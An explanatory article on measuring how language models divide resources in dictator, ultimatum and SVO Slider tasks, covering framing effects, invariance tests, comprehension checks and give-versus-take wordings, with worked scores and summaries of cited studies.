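# How wording, stakes and answer format affect the way language models divide resources

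## Allocation tasks and the claim that they demand little capability

In an allocation task, one party divides a resource between itself and a second party, who has no say in the result. Economists and psychologists have long used such tasks to measure how much people care about others, and researchers have recently started giving them to language models. A model's answer is a single number, and a larger gift suggests that the model puts more weight on the other party's payoff. The number is harder to interpret than it looks, because it can change a great deal when only the description of the task changes.

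In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) told Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, that it was Player A and had to divide a pot of money with Player B. Scout offered about 45% of the pot. They also reworded the game as a currency trade in which a seller may offer a buyer a discount of any size, and if the buyer declines, the seller gets the full market price elsewhere. The buyer gains whatever the seller gives up, so the arithmetic is the same as in the original game. In the trading versions, Scout's offers fell to zero.

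On the first result Scout looks fair-minded and on the second it looks selfish. It may be neither.

### The dictator game and its human benchmark

The dictator game is the simplest allocation task. One player, the dictator, receives a sum such as $100 and chooses an amount g to give to a recipient, usually an anonymous stranger. The dictator keeps 100 − g, and the game ends. A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing. The ultimatum game differs only in that the recipient may reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. This gives even a selfish player a reason to offer something.

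Cook and colleagues used a slightly unusual version in which Player B can refuse the offer, but a refusal gives the whole pot to Player A. Because a refusal cannot hurt Player A, the incentives match those of the ordinary dictator game, although the wording is closer to that of the ultimatum game.

People give more than pure self-interest predicts. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-study of more than a hundred published experiments, found an average gift of about 28% of the sum. Gifts vary widely between people, and roughly a third of dictators give nothing. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one reanalysis, by Zhang and Ortmann (2014), which found the meta-study robust except in how it coded experiments that let the dictator take money as well as give it.

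Language models usually give more than this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, measured an average gift of 46.4% from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, under a neutral prompt. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight models from eight companies and found most centred on an even split.

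The models are not necessarily more altruistic than people. Human dictators typically divide money they could take home, while a model's $100 exists only in the prompt. Einwiller and colleagues' possible explanations include a lack of self-interest and the use of fairness as a safe stock answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists altruism, fairness norms and concern for self-image as possible reasons for human giving. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the psychological discomfort of departing from the norm of an equal split, so a dictator who gives half may be following that norm while caring little about the recipient.

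### The SVO Slider Measure

In the ordinary dictator game, the dictator gives up a dollar for every dollar the recipient gets. The SVO Slider Measure, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf published in 2011, varies that rate. SVO stands for social value orientation, the weight a person puts on other people's outcomes relative to their own. The measure has six items with nine options each, and every option is a pair of numbers, with the chooser's points first and the other party's second. In the fifth item, for example, the chooser always gets 85 points and decides only how many the other party gets, from 15 to 85.

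To score the six choices, the researcher averages the points to self and the points to the other, subtracts 50 from each average, and converts the ratio into an angle:

SVO angle = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* that the options centre on 50 points, so the subtraction moves the origin to (50, 50). An angle of zero means the other party gets exactly 50 points on average, and a negative angle means they get less. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) give the cut-offs in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. A chooser counts as an altruist above 57.15°, as cooperative (many authors write "prosocial") between 22.45° and 57.15°, as an individualist between −12.04° and 22.45°, and as competitive below −12.04°.

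The table works through four ways of answering the items that Saponara and colleagues print.

| Item | Smallest gap | Most for self | Always option 1 | Always option 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (75, 75) | (100, 50) | (100, 50) | (50, 100) |
| 2 | (100, 50) | (100, 50) | (85, 15) | (100, 50) |
| 3 | (85, 85) | (85, 85) | (50, 100) | (85, 85) |
| 4 | (63, 68) | (85, 15) | (50, 100) | (85, 15) |
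| 5 | (85, 85) | (85, 85) | (85, 85) | (85, 15) |
| 6 | (85, 85) | (100, 50) | (100, 50) | (85, 85) |
| Mean | (82.2, 74.7) | (92.5, 55.8) | (78.3, 66.7) | (81.7, 58.3) |
| Angle | 37.5° | 7.8° | 30.5° | 14.7° |

A chooser who always picks the smallest gap between the two parties gives 493 points to self and 448 to the other, for means of 82.17 and 74.67. Subtracting 50 from each mean leaves 32.17 and 24.67. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.767, which is the tangent of 37.5°, an angle well inside the cooperative band.

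The chooser who wants the most for itself scores 7.8°, which classifies it as an individualist. Its fifth answer is a tie because every option gives it 85. The score in the table comes from breaking that tie in the other party's favour, and it would fall to −7.8° if the tie were broken the other way. Both patterns occur in real people, as 8° and 37° are two of the three most common scores in the human sample that Saponara and colleagues used.

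The last two columns show respondents that ignore the payoffs. One that always picks the first option scores 30.5° and is mistaken for cooperative, and one that always picks the last option is mistaken for an individualist.

### The case for calling these tasks capability-light

A measure is capability-light if its score depends little on how well the model reads, calculates or reasons. The argument that allocation tasks are capability-light is roughly that they require no strategy. The model makes one choice, or six unconnected ones in the Slider Measure, and the recipient cannot respond, so the model has no opponent to predict and no later moves to plan. According to this argument, if two models still answer differently, the difference must come from how much they value the other party's payoff rather than from better strategy.

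Researchers have made versions of this argument since they first gave these tasks to language models. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) used a two-option dictator game to study a model's preferences, reasoning that mistaken beliefs about another player could not interfere. Cook and colleagues preferred the dictator game to the ultimatum game for a similar reason, since a generous ultimatum offer may reflect only fear of rejection. *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* draws the same contrast, treating the ultimatum game as a mixture of fairness, strategic reasoning and willingness to punish.

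A second experiment by Cook and colleagues uses a task that demands considerable capability. Models play an unemployed worker who receives a wage offer each day and must either accept it permanently or wait for a better one. Nearly every model sometimes accepted a wage below its unemployment benefit, which is a mistake, and larger models tended to do better. Any estimate of a model's patience from this task therefore also depends a good deal on its competence. In the dictator game, no gift from $0 to $100 is a mistake in this sense, because any amount could fit someone's preferences.

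But when no answer is wrong, a confused answer looks like a sincere one. Cook and colleagues concede that their statistical model of fairness could rationalise essentially any behaviour in the dictator game. The Slider Measure is hardly stricter. In its second item, the option (85, 15) leaves both parties worse off than (100, 50) but is the right choice for a competitor who wants the widest possible gap.

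Evidence from a model's internal activity complicates the argument further. Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features, to find the features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that distinguish a "generous" from a "selfish" decision maker. They sorted these features by whether they were more active on multi-step problems, such as school mathematics, or on quick judgements, such as whether a sentence is positive. They then ran the generous prompt with each group set to the values it takes under the selfish one. Changing the features linked to multi-step problems cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the other group.

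So the choice seems to share some mechanisms with explicit reasoning, at least in one small model. This doesn't show that the choice requires reasoning skill, and Zhang and colleagues caution that their labels for the features are only descriptive. They also steered the model toward generosity and toward selfishness while it answered three short reasoning puzzles, and its answers barely changed.

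### What a model must still do

Allocation tasks still require some capability. The model must at least keep track of which payoff is its own. A purely self-interested model that reversed the two columns of the Slider Measure would maximise the other party's payoff instead of its own. It would score 61.4° and be classified as an altruist, whereas it would score 7.8° if it read the columns correctly.

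The model must also connect its answer to the payoffs. In the prompts of Cook and colleagues, the answer is a proportion p, the share that Player A offers, so a model that mistook p for the share kept would turn a small offer into a large one. In the currency version, p is a discount, and the model has to work out that a discount benefits the buyer. Some designs help with this step. The prompt in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gives a sample division in which one player gets $60 and the other $40, although such an example also shows the model two particular numbers.

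The tasks require a little arithmetic. A dictator must subtract the gift from the total, and a model that answers with a proportion may have to multiply it by a pot of $510. The Slider Measure prints both payoffs, so the model doesn't have to subtract, but it must compare nine pairs. Finally, the model must give its answer in a usable form, whether a single digit, a whole number of dollars, or a decimal inside a small block of structured text. Einwiller and colleagues let models answer freely, had the same model reduce its own reply to numbers, and dropped refusals and invalid results from the analysis. A model can fail at any of these steps. Gemma 3, a Google model, defended a near-zero offer as a bet that the other player would accept something rather than nothing, even though a refusal would have given it the entire pot.

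Descriptions of these experiments often use three technical terms. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message, such as "You are a helpful assistant." Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) is. Near zero, the model almost always produces the most likely token, and at higher settings it produces others more often. Token probabilities are the likelihoods that the model assigns to each possible next token before it produces one.

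These settings affect what counts as the model's answer. Einwiller and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and ran each of ten neutral wordings ten times. Zhang and colleagues instead took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid gifts, rescaled their probabilities and computed the average gift. If "50" had a probability of 0.9 and "0" had 0.1, the average would be a gift of 45, an amount the model would never name.

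### The invariance test

Suppose a model's choices depend only on who ends up with what. Two prompts that differ in wording but offer the same set of final allocations are payoff-equivalent, and they should then get equivalent answers. This is the invariance test. With s for the payoff to self and o for the payoff to the other, it requires that for every available pair

P(choose (s, o) | prompt 1) = P(choose (s, o) | prompt 2)

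The test compares allocations, so the literal answers may differ. If a researcher reverses the nine options of a Slider item, a model that picked option 1 should now pick option 9. The test also compares probabilities, because a model sampled at a temperature of 1.0 can answer the same prompt in two ways. In the terms of *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a chooser with outcome-based preferences would pass, but one with language-based preferences might not, because it responds to the description as well as the outcome.

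Very small changes in wording can alter how models divide resources. Einwiller and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", which is the same currency. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports a similar effect in shared-resource games where the prompt suggests a default amount. A model could put high probability on the default under one wording and almost none under a trivial rephrasing, so its susceptibility to the default depends on both the model and the prompt.

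Llama 4 Scout's drop from 45% to zero is less clearly a failure than it first appears, because a change of role may explain much of it. The trading prompts ask what the trader, or the user, should choose, which makes Scout an adviser instead of a player. When Cook and colleagues had Scout advise Player A in the undisguised game, without the currency story but with a reminder that Player A wanted as many points as possible, it recommended offers of only about 1%.

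When two prompts really are payoff-equivalent and the answers still differ, there are at least four possible causes, one of which is noise. A model that splits evenly in six runs out of ten and keeps everything in the other four will sometimes, by chance, split evenly under one wording and keep everything under the other.

Another is a response habit, such as choosing a familiar number or a particular position in the list. Cook and colleagues saw models cite the academic literature on these games in their explanations, and suspect that the trading story worked partly by making models less likely to draw on that literature. A model trained on reports that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50% can reproduce that range without weighing anyone's payoff.

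The model may also have misunderstood one version, for example by missing that a discount benefits the buyer. Or it may have understood both and have a preference that depends on context, sharing with a partner in a game but conceding nothing to an institutional buyer in a market. People also give less as social distance grows, and few would call a currency trader stingy for selling at the market price.

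Repeating each prompt many times would show how much the answers vary by chance, but it might not distinguish between a habit, a misreading and a context-dependent preference, because each can produce the same answer in every run.

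## Checking that a model has understood the allocation task

A misreading is the easiest of these explanations to test, because a researcher can ask the model who would receive what. Experimenters routinely do this with people. In *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (2015), each dictator had 20 cents and, before choosing, had to say which transfer would maximise their own bonus (0 cents) and which would maximise the other participant's (20 cents). A wrong answer to either question ended the survey without payment. The dictators in *Gender differences in altruism* (2016) also had 20 cents and two comprehension questions, and the experimenters automatically excluded anyone who failed one.

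Questions like these seem to be missing from published work on allocation tasks with language models. The closest substitutes are control games with different incentives and comprehension tests for other, more complicated games.

### Restating the payoffs

The most direct check is to give the model a sample answer and ask for both payoffs. In the first-person prompt that Cook and colleagues used, the model picks a proportion p of the pot to offer. With a pot of $510 and p = 0.3, the recipient should get $153 and the decider $357. A model that misreads p as the share it keeps would swap these amounts. The sample answer should not be 0.5, because both readings then give each side $255.

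Asking for both payoffs matters most when the prompt contains only one of them. In the currency-trading version, a buyer pays (1 − p) × $201,000 for a position worth $201,000. The prompt doesn't state the buyer's gain, so the model has to work out that at p = 0.1 the trader receives $180,900 and the buyer gains $20,100. The wording is also a little unclear. It first mentions offering a portion of the position and then selling the entire position at a discount of p, so a model could reasonably read p as the portion.

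Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, define x in one of their prompts as the other player's allocation and $100 − x as the amount the model keeps. A model can restate that prompt correctly by doing little more than copying and subtracting. Passing the check on one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model understands another, so each wording in a study needs its own check.

The model should also know that the game is played only once. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) notes that an offer above zero suggests a motive other than self-interest only if the proposer understands this. A proposer who expects to meet the recipient again has a self-interested reason to be generous.

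People answer comprehension questions just before they choose, and working out that a transfer of zero earns them the most might change their choice. With a model, a researcher can avoid this by asking the questions in a separate conversation that starts from the same prompt. This shows how often the model understands the prompt, but not whether it understood it in any particular run.

### Slider items with a near-obvious answer

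Some allocation tasks have built-in checks. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* lists "clear consistency checks" among the reasons researchers choose the SVO Slider Measure. Two of the measure's six items are especially useful as checks.

In the second item, both payoffs rise together, from (85, 15) to (100, 50). A chooser who is selfish, is generous or wants the smallest gap should pick (100, 50). In the fifth item, the chooser always gets 85 and the other party's payoff falls from 85 to 15. Anyone who cares even slightly about the other party, or about equality, should pick (85, 85). A purely selfish chooser has no reason to prefer any of the nine options, so the fifth item is a weaker check than the second.

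The order of the options also helps detect models that answer by position. In the version that Saponara and colleagues print, the obvious answer comes last in the second item and first in the fifth, so a model that always picks the first option fails the second item, and one that always picks the last fails the fifth. A model that picks at random gets both right about once in 81 attempts.

The angle alone would not reveal a random respondent. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* reports that the measure classifies random responses unevenly, probably because of where their average falls. If every option is equally likely, the average payoffs are about 80.1 to self and 62.6 to the other, which gives an angle of 22.7°. That is almost exactly on the border between individualist and cooperative, so a random respondent will usually receive one of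 those two labels and hardly ever an extreme one.

A chooser can also fail the check items on purpose. Suppose it values an option at s + w·o, where s is its own payoff, o is the other's payoff and w is the weight it puts on o. A spiteful chooser has a negative w.

- In the second item, moving from (85, 15) to (100, 50) changes the value by 15 + 35w. This is positive unless w is below −3/7, or about −0.43.
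- In the fifth item, moving from (85, 15) to (85, 85) changes the value by 70w, which is negative for any spiteful chooser.

A mildly spiteful chooser therefore fails only the fifth item, where it can reduce the other party's points without giving up any of its own. A chooser willing to give up 15 points so that the other party gets 35 fewer fails both items, even though it understands the task.

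The remaining items help distinguish spite from confusion. A chooser who wants to be as far ahead as possible picks (100, 50) in the first and last items, (85, 85) in the third and (85, 15) in the other three. It scores −16.3°, which correctly classifies it as competitive. A model that always picks the first option would choose (85, 15) in the second item, which requires a weight below −0.43, and (50, 100) over (85, 15) in the fourth, which requires a weight above 0.41. No single weight fits both choices, so a habit or a misreading is much more likely than spite.

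However, these items miss a serious error, because a selfish model that swaps the two columns still passes both. In the second item, the last option has the largest number in each column, so swapping them makes no difference. In the fifth, the model maximises the wrong column and chooses (85, 85). It then scores 61.4° overall and is classified as an altruist. Asking the model to restate the payoffs would catch the error.

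### Comparing the dictator and ultimatum games

Another check is to change the incentives and see whether the answers move in the right direction. The ultimatum game suits this because it differs from the dictator game only in that the recipient can refuse the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. Suppose g is the gift a chooser likes best as a dictator. In the ultimatum game, offering less than g would give the chooser a division it likes no better and make refusal more likely, so it should offer at least g. This holds for both selfish and generous choosers, provided they care only about the final payoffs, prefer their favourite division to no money at all, and expect larger offers to be accepted more often.

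Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran this comparison on ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They took their ultimatum instructions from an earlier experiment in villages in Northeast India and adapted them for the dictator game. They tested each model in both games at five stakes, from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and at two levels of starting wealth, 0 or 493 rupees. They queried each model 150 times in each of these 20 conditions, at its default temperature.

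The table shows the mean share given, averaged across the five stakes. The last column shows the number of stakes at which the ultimatum offer was larger.

| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Stakes with a larger ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% | 1 of 5 |
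| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% | 5 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 5 of 5 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% | 0 of 5 |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% | 5 of 5 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% | 1 of 5 |

Only five of the ten models generally offered more in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can retaliate, than in the game without retaliation. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five failed to distinguish the two games.

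If that is right, failure doesn't depend simply on a model's generation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the set, passed at every stake except the largest, while its successors GPT-4 and GPT-4o failed at all five. Sonnet 4.5, among the newest models tested, failed at four. There is some doubt about which versions were tested, because the identifiers listed for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 are those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo's passes are also less certain, because 524 of its 3,000 replies are missing from the analysis. Polachek and colleagues asked for a bare number and dropped replies that strayed too far from that format.

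The five models that failed may have been following a firm norm of splitting equally rather than misunderstanding the task. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in every dictator run at three of the five stakes, and GPT-4 averaged 49%. Such a norm would explain the large dictator gifts, but it predicts an equal split in the ultimatum game too. It can explain why a model gives the same share in both games, which Polachek and colleagues wouldn't count as strategic behaviour, but not a fall from 49% in the dictator game to 22% in the ultimatum game.

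The instructions explain the fall better. Both prompts include advice that the smallest possible offer earns the most money. This advice is two sentences long in the dictator prompt and five in the ultimatum prompt, where it explains why a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer and why the proposer should therefore offer the minimum. The original experimenters chose this wording to elicit low offers. It may well have worked on people, who offered about 19% on average in that experiment, compared with about 40% typically in ultimatum games. A model that follows the longer argument will offer less in the ultimatum game even if it has understood the effect of a refusal.

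This seems to happen with DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Polachek and colleagues print two examples of that reasoning from the 20-rupee ultimatum game. In both, the model writes that people often reject low offers and that a rejection would leave it with nothing. In one, it also writes repeatedly that the instructions are "pushing" it towards an offer of 1 rupee, and suggests that the experiment may be testing whether participants follow the advice. Both examples end with an offer of 5 rupees, but the model's most common offer across all its ultimatum runs was 1 rupee. So at least one model could describe retaliation accurately and still make tiny offers under this prompt.

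Polachek and colleagues also tested a version of the ultimatum prompt with the sentence "Respond as if you are human" added near the end, repeating an instruction from the beginning. In their regression, this raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30 percentage points, roughly the whole gap between its dictator gifts and its ultimatum offers, and GPT-4's by 15 points. The repetition gave the model no new information about what happens after a refusal, so Kimi K1.5's low offers probably had more to do with how it weighed conflicting instructions than with misunderstanding the task. This explanation doesn't fit every model, as the same sentence lowered Sonnet 4.5's offers by about 7 points.

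Sonnet 4.5 may have given a familiar number for each game. At two of the stakes, it offered exactly 40% in every ultimatum run, which is close to the usual human average. At 2,000 rupees, it gave only 20% as a dictator and passed the test comfortably. An inability to tell the two games apart would be unlikely to depend on the size of the pot. A chooser might also feel more responsible for a recipient who has no say, which would be a preference that depends on context.

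The same problem affects the models that passed. The dictator prompt also recommends the minimum, and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing, which could reflect strategy, selfishness or obedience. The prompt also keeps some terms from the ultimatum game, calling the model a "proposer" who makes an "offer" and, in one sentence, calling the receiver the responder. A cleaner comparison would drop the advice from both prompts and change only the sentence about what the recipient can do. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* contains a suitable dictator version, in which the other player "simply receives your choice".

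### A dictator prompt that lets the recipient refuse

Cook and colleagues kept their dictator game very close to the ultimatum game. The recipient may refuse in both, and only the consequence for the decider changes. In their dictator game, a refusal leaves the decider with the whole pot, so a selfish decider would prefer one, while a generous decider has a reason to want the offer accepted only for the recipient's sake.

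The explanations that Cook and colleagues recorded suggest that some models missed this. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, offered 40%, explaining that offers of 40% to 50% are commonly accepted and that this one balanced fairness with maximising its own share. That reasoning would be sensible in the ultimatum game, but here the decider loses 40% of the pot if the offer is accepted and nothing if it is refused. Gemma 3's defence of its near-zero offer as a bet on acceptance also treats acceptance as something the decider needs.

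Phi 4 used ultimatum-game reasoning to justify a generous offer, while Gemma 3 used it to justify a selfish one. The error is hard to correct for because it doesn't push scores in one direction. A researcher also can't treat the payoff-maximising answer as proof of understanding, since Gemma 3 gave that answer partly for a reason that applies to a different game.

A third explanation shows the limits of asking a model to restate the rules. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, correctly noted that a refusal would leave it with the entire pot, so it would probably have answered a question about refusals correctly. It then recommended an offer of 45%, partly to give both sides "an incentive to accept the offer". The aim may have been for the recipient to get the money, but the passage reads more like an attempt to secure a deal.

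These explanations are weak evidence about what produced the answer, since a model can write a plausible justification for a number it would have given anyway. Asking for a rationale changed the average dictator offer by no more than about 6 percentage points in any of the ten models. This suggests that writing the explanation didn't create the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the explanation is accurate.

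Cook and colleagues therefore used another check, which they call the pie game. Player A divides the pot between two accounts, and Player B chooses which one to take. Player B will presumably take the larger account and leave Player A the smaller one, so Player A should make them equal, whether selfish or fair. The game thus has a near-obvious answer, like the second Slider item. The eight models that played it averaged close to half in most versions. Mistral Small 3.1 did worst, averaging almost 60% when it was advising Player A without giving a rationale.

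The pie game is quite informative for Gemma 3, which offered nothing in the dictator game and about half in the pie game. It evidently responded to what Player B could do, regardless of what it wrote about acceptance. The pie game is much less informative for Phi 4, which gave about half in both games. A model that understood the games and preferred equality would do this, but so would a model that answers 50% to any question about sharing money.

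To check whether a model that splits evenly has understood the task, we need a version in which the equal division is not at 50. Zhang and colleagues wrote a prompt that could be used for this. The model again chooses x and keeps $100 − x, but the other player receives only $0.25x. The payoffs are equal when 0.25x = 100 − x, which gives x = 80 and $20 for each player. An answer of 50 would leave the model with $50 and the other player with $12.50. A model could choose 50 deliberately, since three quarters of any money given is lost. But if its response describes the 50 as an equal split of the money, it has either misread the payoffs or answered 50 out of habit.

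### Whether comprehension varies with capability

If weaker models misread these tasks more often, differences between models' scores will partly reflect capability. The most relevant evidence comes from tests of models on other games.

Saponara and colleagues gave eight models a comprehension test for the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. The pot grows with each pass, and the player who stops takes 75% of it. Each question described a short sequence of moves, and the model had to work out how many points one player would receive. Most had an overall success probability above 97%, but three smaller models, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, scored below 23%.

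This evidence that comprehension depends on capability looks strong, but it has two limitations. First, the overall score is the product of the success probabilities on the separate questions, so one difficult question can sharply lower it. Even a model that answered each of six questions correctly 80% of the time would score only 26%. Second, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano failed one question almost every time. That question requires the model to follow the game decision by decision and then identify the payoff of the player who did not stop it.

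The other limitation is that the test was about a sequential game, not the Slider Measure, which Saponara and colleagues also gave to these models and which has no sequence of moves to follow. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, as they did when the researchers measured their choices. A model allowed to reason first could do better.

*Indirect tipping* (2026) shows in more detail where models go wrong, again in a different setting, a repeated game. It tested four models, labelled Phi, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, on 100 randomly generated agents each. All four always identified the lowest and highest payoffs available in a round. When given both players' actions and asked for one player's payoff, three models were always right and Llama was right 82% of the time. The models were less accurate at counting how often a player had chosen a given action, with success rates from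 68% for Llama to 97% for Phi.

Many of the errors in both studies thus come from following or counting moves, which a one-shot dictator game doesn't require. This gives some support to the claim that allocation tasks require little capability. But Llama's failures on the single-round payoff question are evidence against it, because an allocation task does require looking up who gets what. Nobody seems to have measured how often models fail at this in the dictator game or the Slider Measure, and it would take little effort to do so.

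### Excluding models that fail

In a study of ten models, excluding one that misunderstood the task removes a tenth of the sample, whereas excluding one confused participant from a study of several hundred people usually changes little. The remaining models may also differ from the excluded one in more than comprehension.

The danger is greatest when the check uses the same behaviour the researcher wants to measure. Across all ten models in the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, the average dictator gift was about 25%. The five models that passed the comparison gave about 15%, and the five that failed gave about 35%. Excluding the models that failed would make language models look much less generous. The test itself causes part of this difference, because a model that already gives half as a dictator has little room to offer more in the ultimatum game. A question about payoffs avoids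 this problem, because a generous model and a selfish one should give the same answer.

Excluding models that fail a comprehension test can also hide the influence of capability. If the excluded models are mostly the smaller ones, the remaining models will cover a narrower range of capability, and a weak correlation between capability and allocation scores among them would be little evidence about models in general. Researchers can also make this kind of selection before an experiment starts. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used GPT-4o because earlier models often lacked consistent competence in games. That is a reasonable choice for studying how a competent model plays, but it leaves open whether different answers from weaker models would have come from their values or from misreading the task.

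Saponara and colleagues kept the three models that failed their test, reasoning that they might still change their behaviour in meaningful ways. One of them, GPT-5.4 Mini, produced the closest match to human play in one version of the Centipede Game after the researchers gave it profiles of human participants' social preferences. Excluding the model would have removed that result, but it is unclear how a model that reliably fails a question about the payoffs came to resemble people so closely.

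A researcher can also keep a model and calculate how much its misreadings might affect its average gift. Suppose the model gives an average of $40 out of $100 and fails the payoff question 18% of the time, as Llama did in *Indirect tipping*. If it misreads the choice prompt equally often, those runs could have contributed between $0 and $18 to the average. Its average gift when it understood the task would then be between (40 − 18)/0.82 and 40/0.82, or about $27 to $49. With a failure rate of 2%, the range would be about $39 to $41.

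## Choosing between giving and taking wordings

If a dictator divides $10 and ends up with $7, an experimenter can describe this as giving $3 or taking $7. A model that leaves the recipient $3 under one description and $5 under the other is responding to something besides the money. The difference might reflect a moral objection to taking or an error in reading the verb. Economists have compared giving with taking in people since the 1990s, with mixed results. Very few studies have made this comparison in language models, and the closest one changed the available choices as well as the wording.

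### Three changes that share a name

Researchers use the label "give versus take" for three different changes to the dictator game.

Relabelling changes only the verb in the prompt. The $10 belongs to nobody at the start, and the dictator states either how much it gives to the recipient or how much it takes for itself.

In a give frame, the dictator starts with the $10 endowment and may give some to the recipient. In a take frame, the recipient starts with the endowment and the dictator may take some of it.

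Adding options to take lets the dictator choose allocations that were not available before. If the dictator has $10 and the recipient has $5, one version might let the dictator give up to $5, and the other might also let the dictator take $1.

| Change | One version | Other version | Same final allocations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Give x of an unowned $10 | Take y of an unowned $10 | Yes |
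| Reassigning the endowment | Dictator holds $10 and gives x | Recipient holds $10 and dictator takes y | Yes, if any amount can move |
| Adding options to take | Give $0 to $5 | Give $0 to $5, or take $1 | No |

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) treats two wordings as payoff-equivalent only if each action in one matches exactly one action with the same payoffs in the other. With a pot of $10, giving x dollars matches taking 10 − x dollars, because both leave the dictator with 10 − x and the recipient with x. Adding an option to only one wording breaks the match. For example, if a dictator who holds $10 can also take $1 from a recipient who holds $5, the resulting allocation ($11, $4) has no counterpart in the version that only allows giving.

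In practice, it is hard to relabel a choice as giving or taking without also changing who seems to own the money. The phrase "take from the other participant" suggests that the money already belongs to that participant, even if the instructions don't specify an owner.

### Letting people take money

Adding options has a fairly consistent effect on people. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* describes an experiment by List (2007) in which the dictator had $10 and the recipient had $5. Dictators in the control group could give between $0 and $5. About 70% gave something, with a peak at $2.50, which left both players with $7.50. Another group could also take $1 from the recipient. In that group, the peak disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice, although only 20% took the dollar. Results were similar when dictators could take up to $5. Bardsley (2008) and Cappelen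 and colleagues (2013) also found a similar pattern.

This is difficult to explain if people care only about who ends up with what, because a new option should then not change the choices of people who don't want it. The 20% who took the dollar could account for the missing peak only if many of them liked taking $1 best, an equal split next, and keeping their $10 least, which would be a strange ranking. It is more likely that the option to take money makes giving nothing look acceptable rather than mean, because giving nothing is no longer the least generous choice.

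A lower average transfer would be much weaker evidence. A purely selfish dictator gives $0 in the control group and takes $1 when allowed to, so its average falls by a dollar even though its preferences are the same. It is better to compare the fall in the share of people who give something with the share who take. If the fall is larger, some people have switched from giving to keeping.

### Moving the endowment

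The evidence on reassigning the endowment is much less consistent. Swope and colleagues (2008) gave the money to the recipient at the start and let the dictator take any amount. Recipients ended up with more than they did in the ordinary give frame. Krupka and Weber (2013) found the same effect when the two players started with equal shares. An equal start has the same possible payoffs as the ordinary game only if the dictator can also give away its own half. A dictator who could only take could never leave the recipient with more than half the pot.

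Five later studies did not replicate the effect: Dreber and colleagues (2013), Grossman and Eckel (2015), Halvorsen (2015), Hauge and colleagues (2016), and Goerg and colleagues (2017). In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) conclude that these failures cast doubt on whether any framing effects exist in the dictator game.

Changing the starting position can easily bring in other differences. Eichenberger and Oberholzer-Gee (1998) found that students who did well in a test gave more to students who did badly than the weaker students left for the stronger ones when they could take. Recipients did better under giving, the reverse of what Swope and colleagues found. But the two groups of dictators also differed in whether they had earned the money, so the verb may have had little effect on the amounts.

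### Changing only the verb

Capraro and Vanzo wanted instructions that differed by a single word. They thought this would be very hard with an ordinary dictator game, so they used an all-or-nothing version in which either the dictator or the recipient got the whole $0.50. Participants chose between an action and its negation, such as "steal from the other participant" and "don't steal from the other participant". The other verbs were take, demand, give, donate and boost. All 567 people in the final sample had correctly identified which choice earned each player the most, so confusion about the payoffs is unlikely to explain the results.

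Overall, 14.1% of participants gave the money away. The share was 5.0% with "boost" and 29.5% with "steal", and the regression estimates imply about 9% with "give" and 15% with "take". Participants were significantly more generous with "steal" than with every other verb, but the difference between "give" and "take" was not significant.

That null result is weak evidence, because only about 95 participants saw each verb. On Capraro and Vanzo's estimates, the odds of the generous choice were about 1.9 times as high with "take" as with "give", with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.8 to 4.6. The data are therefore compatible with both no effect and quite a large one.

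The all-or-nothing format also limits the result. *Playing with words* (2021), a follow-up in which recipients could choose the wording that the dictator would see, cautions that findings from this format may not extend to the standard dictator game. Many recipients chose words that made a generous decision more likely, which suggests that people partly anticipate these effects. But recipients avoided "demand", although it worked about as well for them as "take".

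### The social-norm account

Krupka and Weber explain their result by what people consider socially appropriate. Taking everything from someone seems worse than failing to give them anything, even when the final payoffs are identical. We can write this account as

value of an action = money kept + k × appropriateness of the action under this wording

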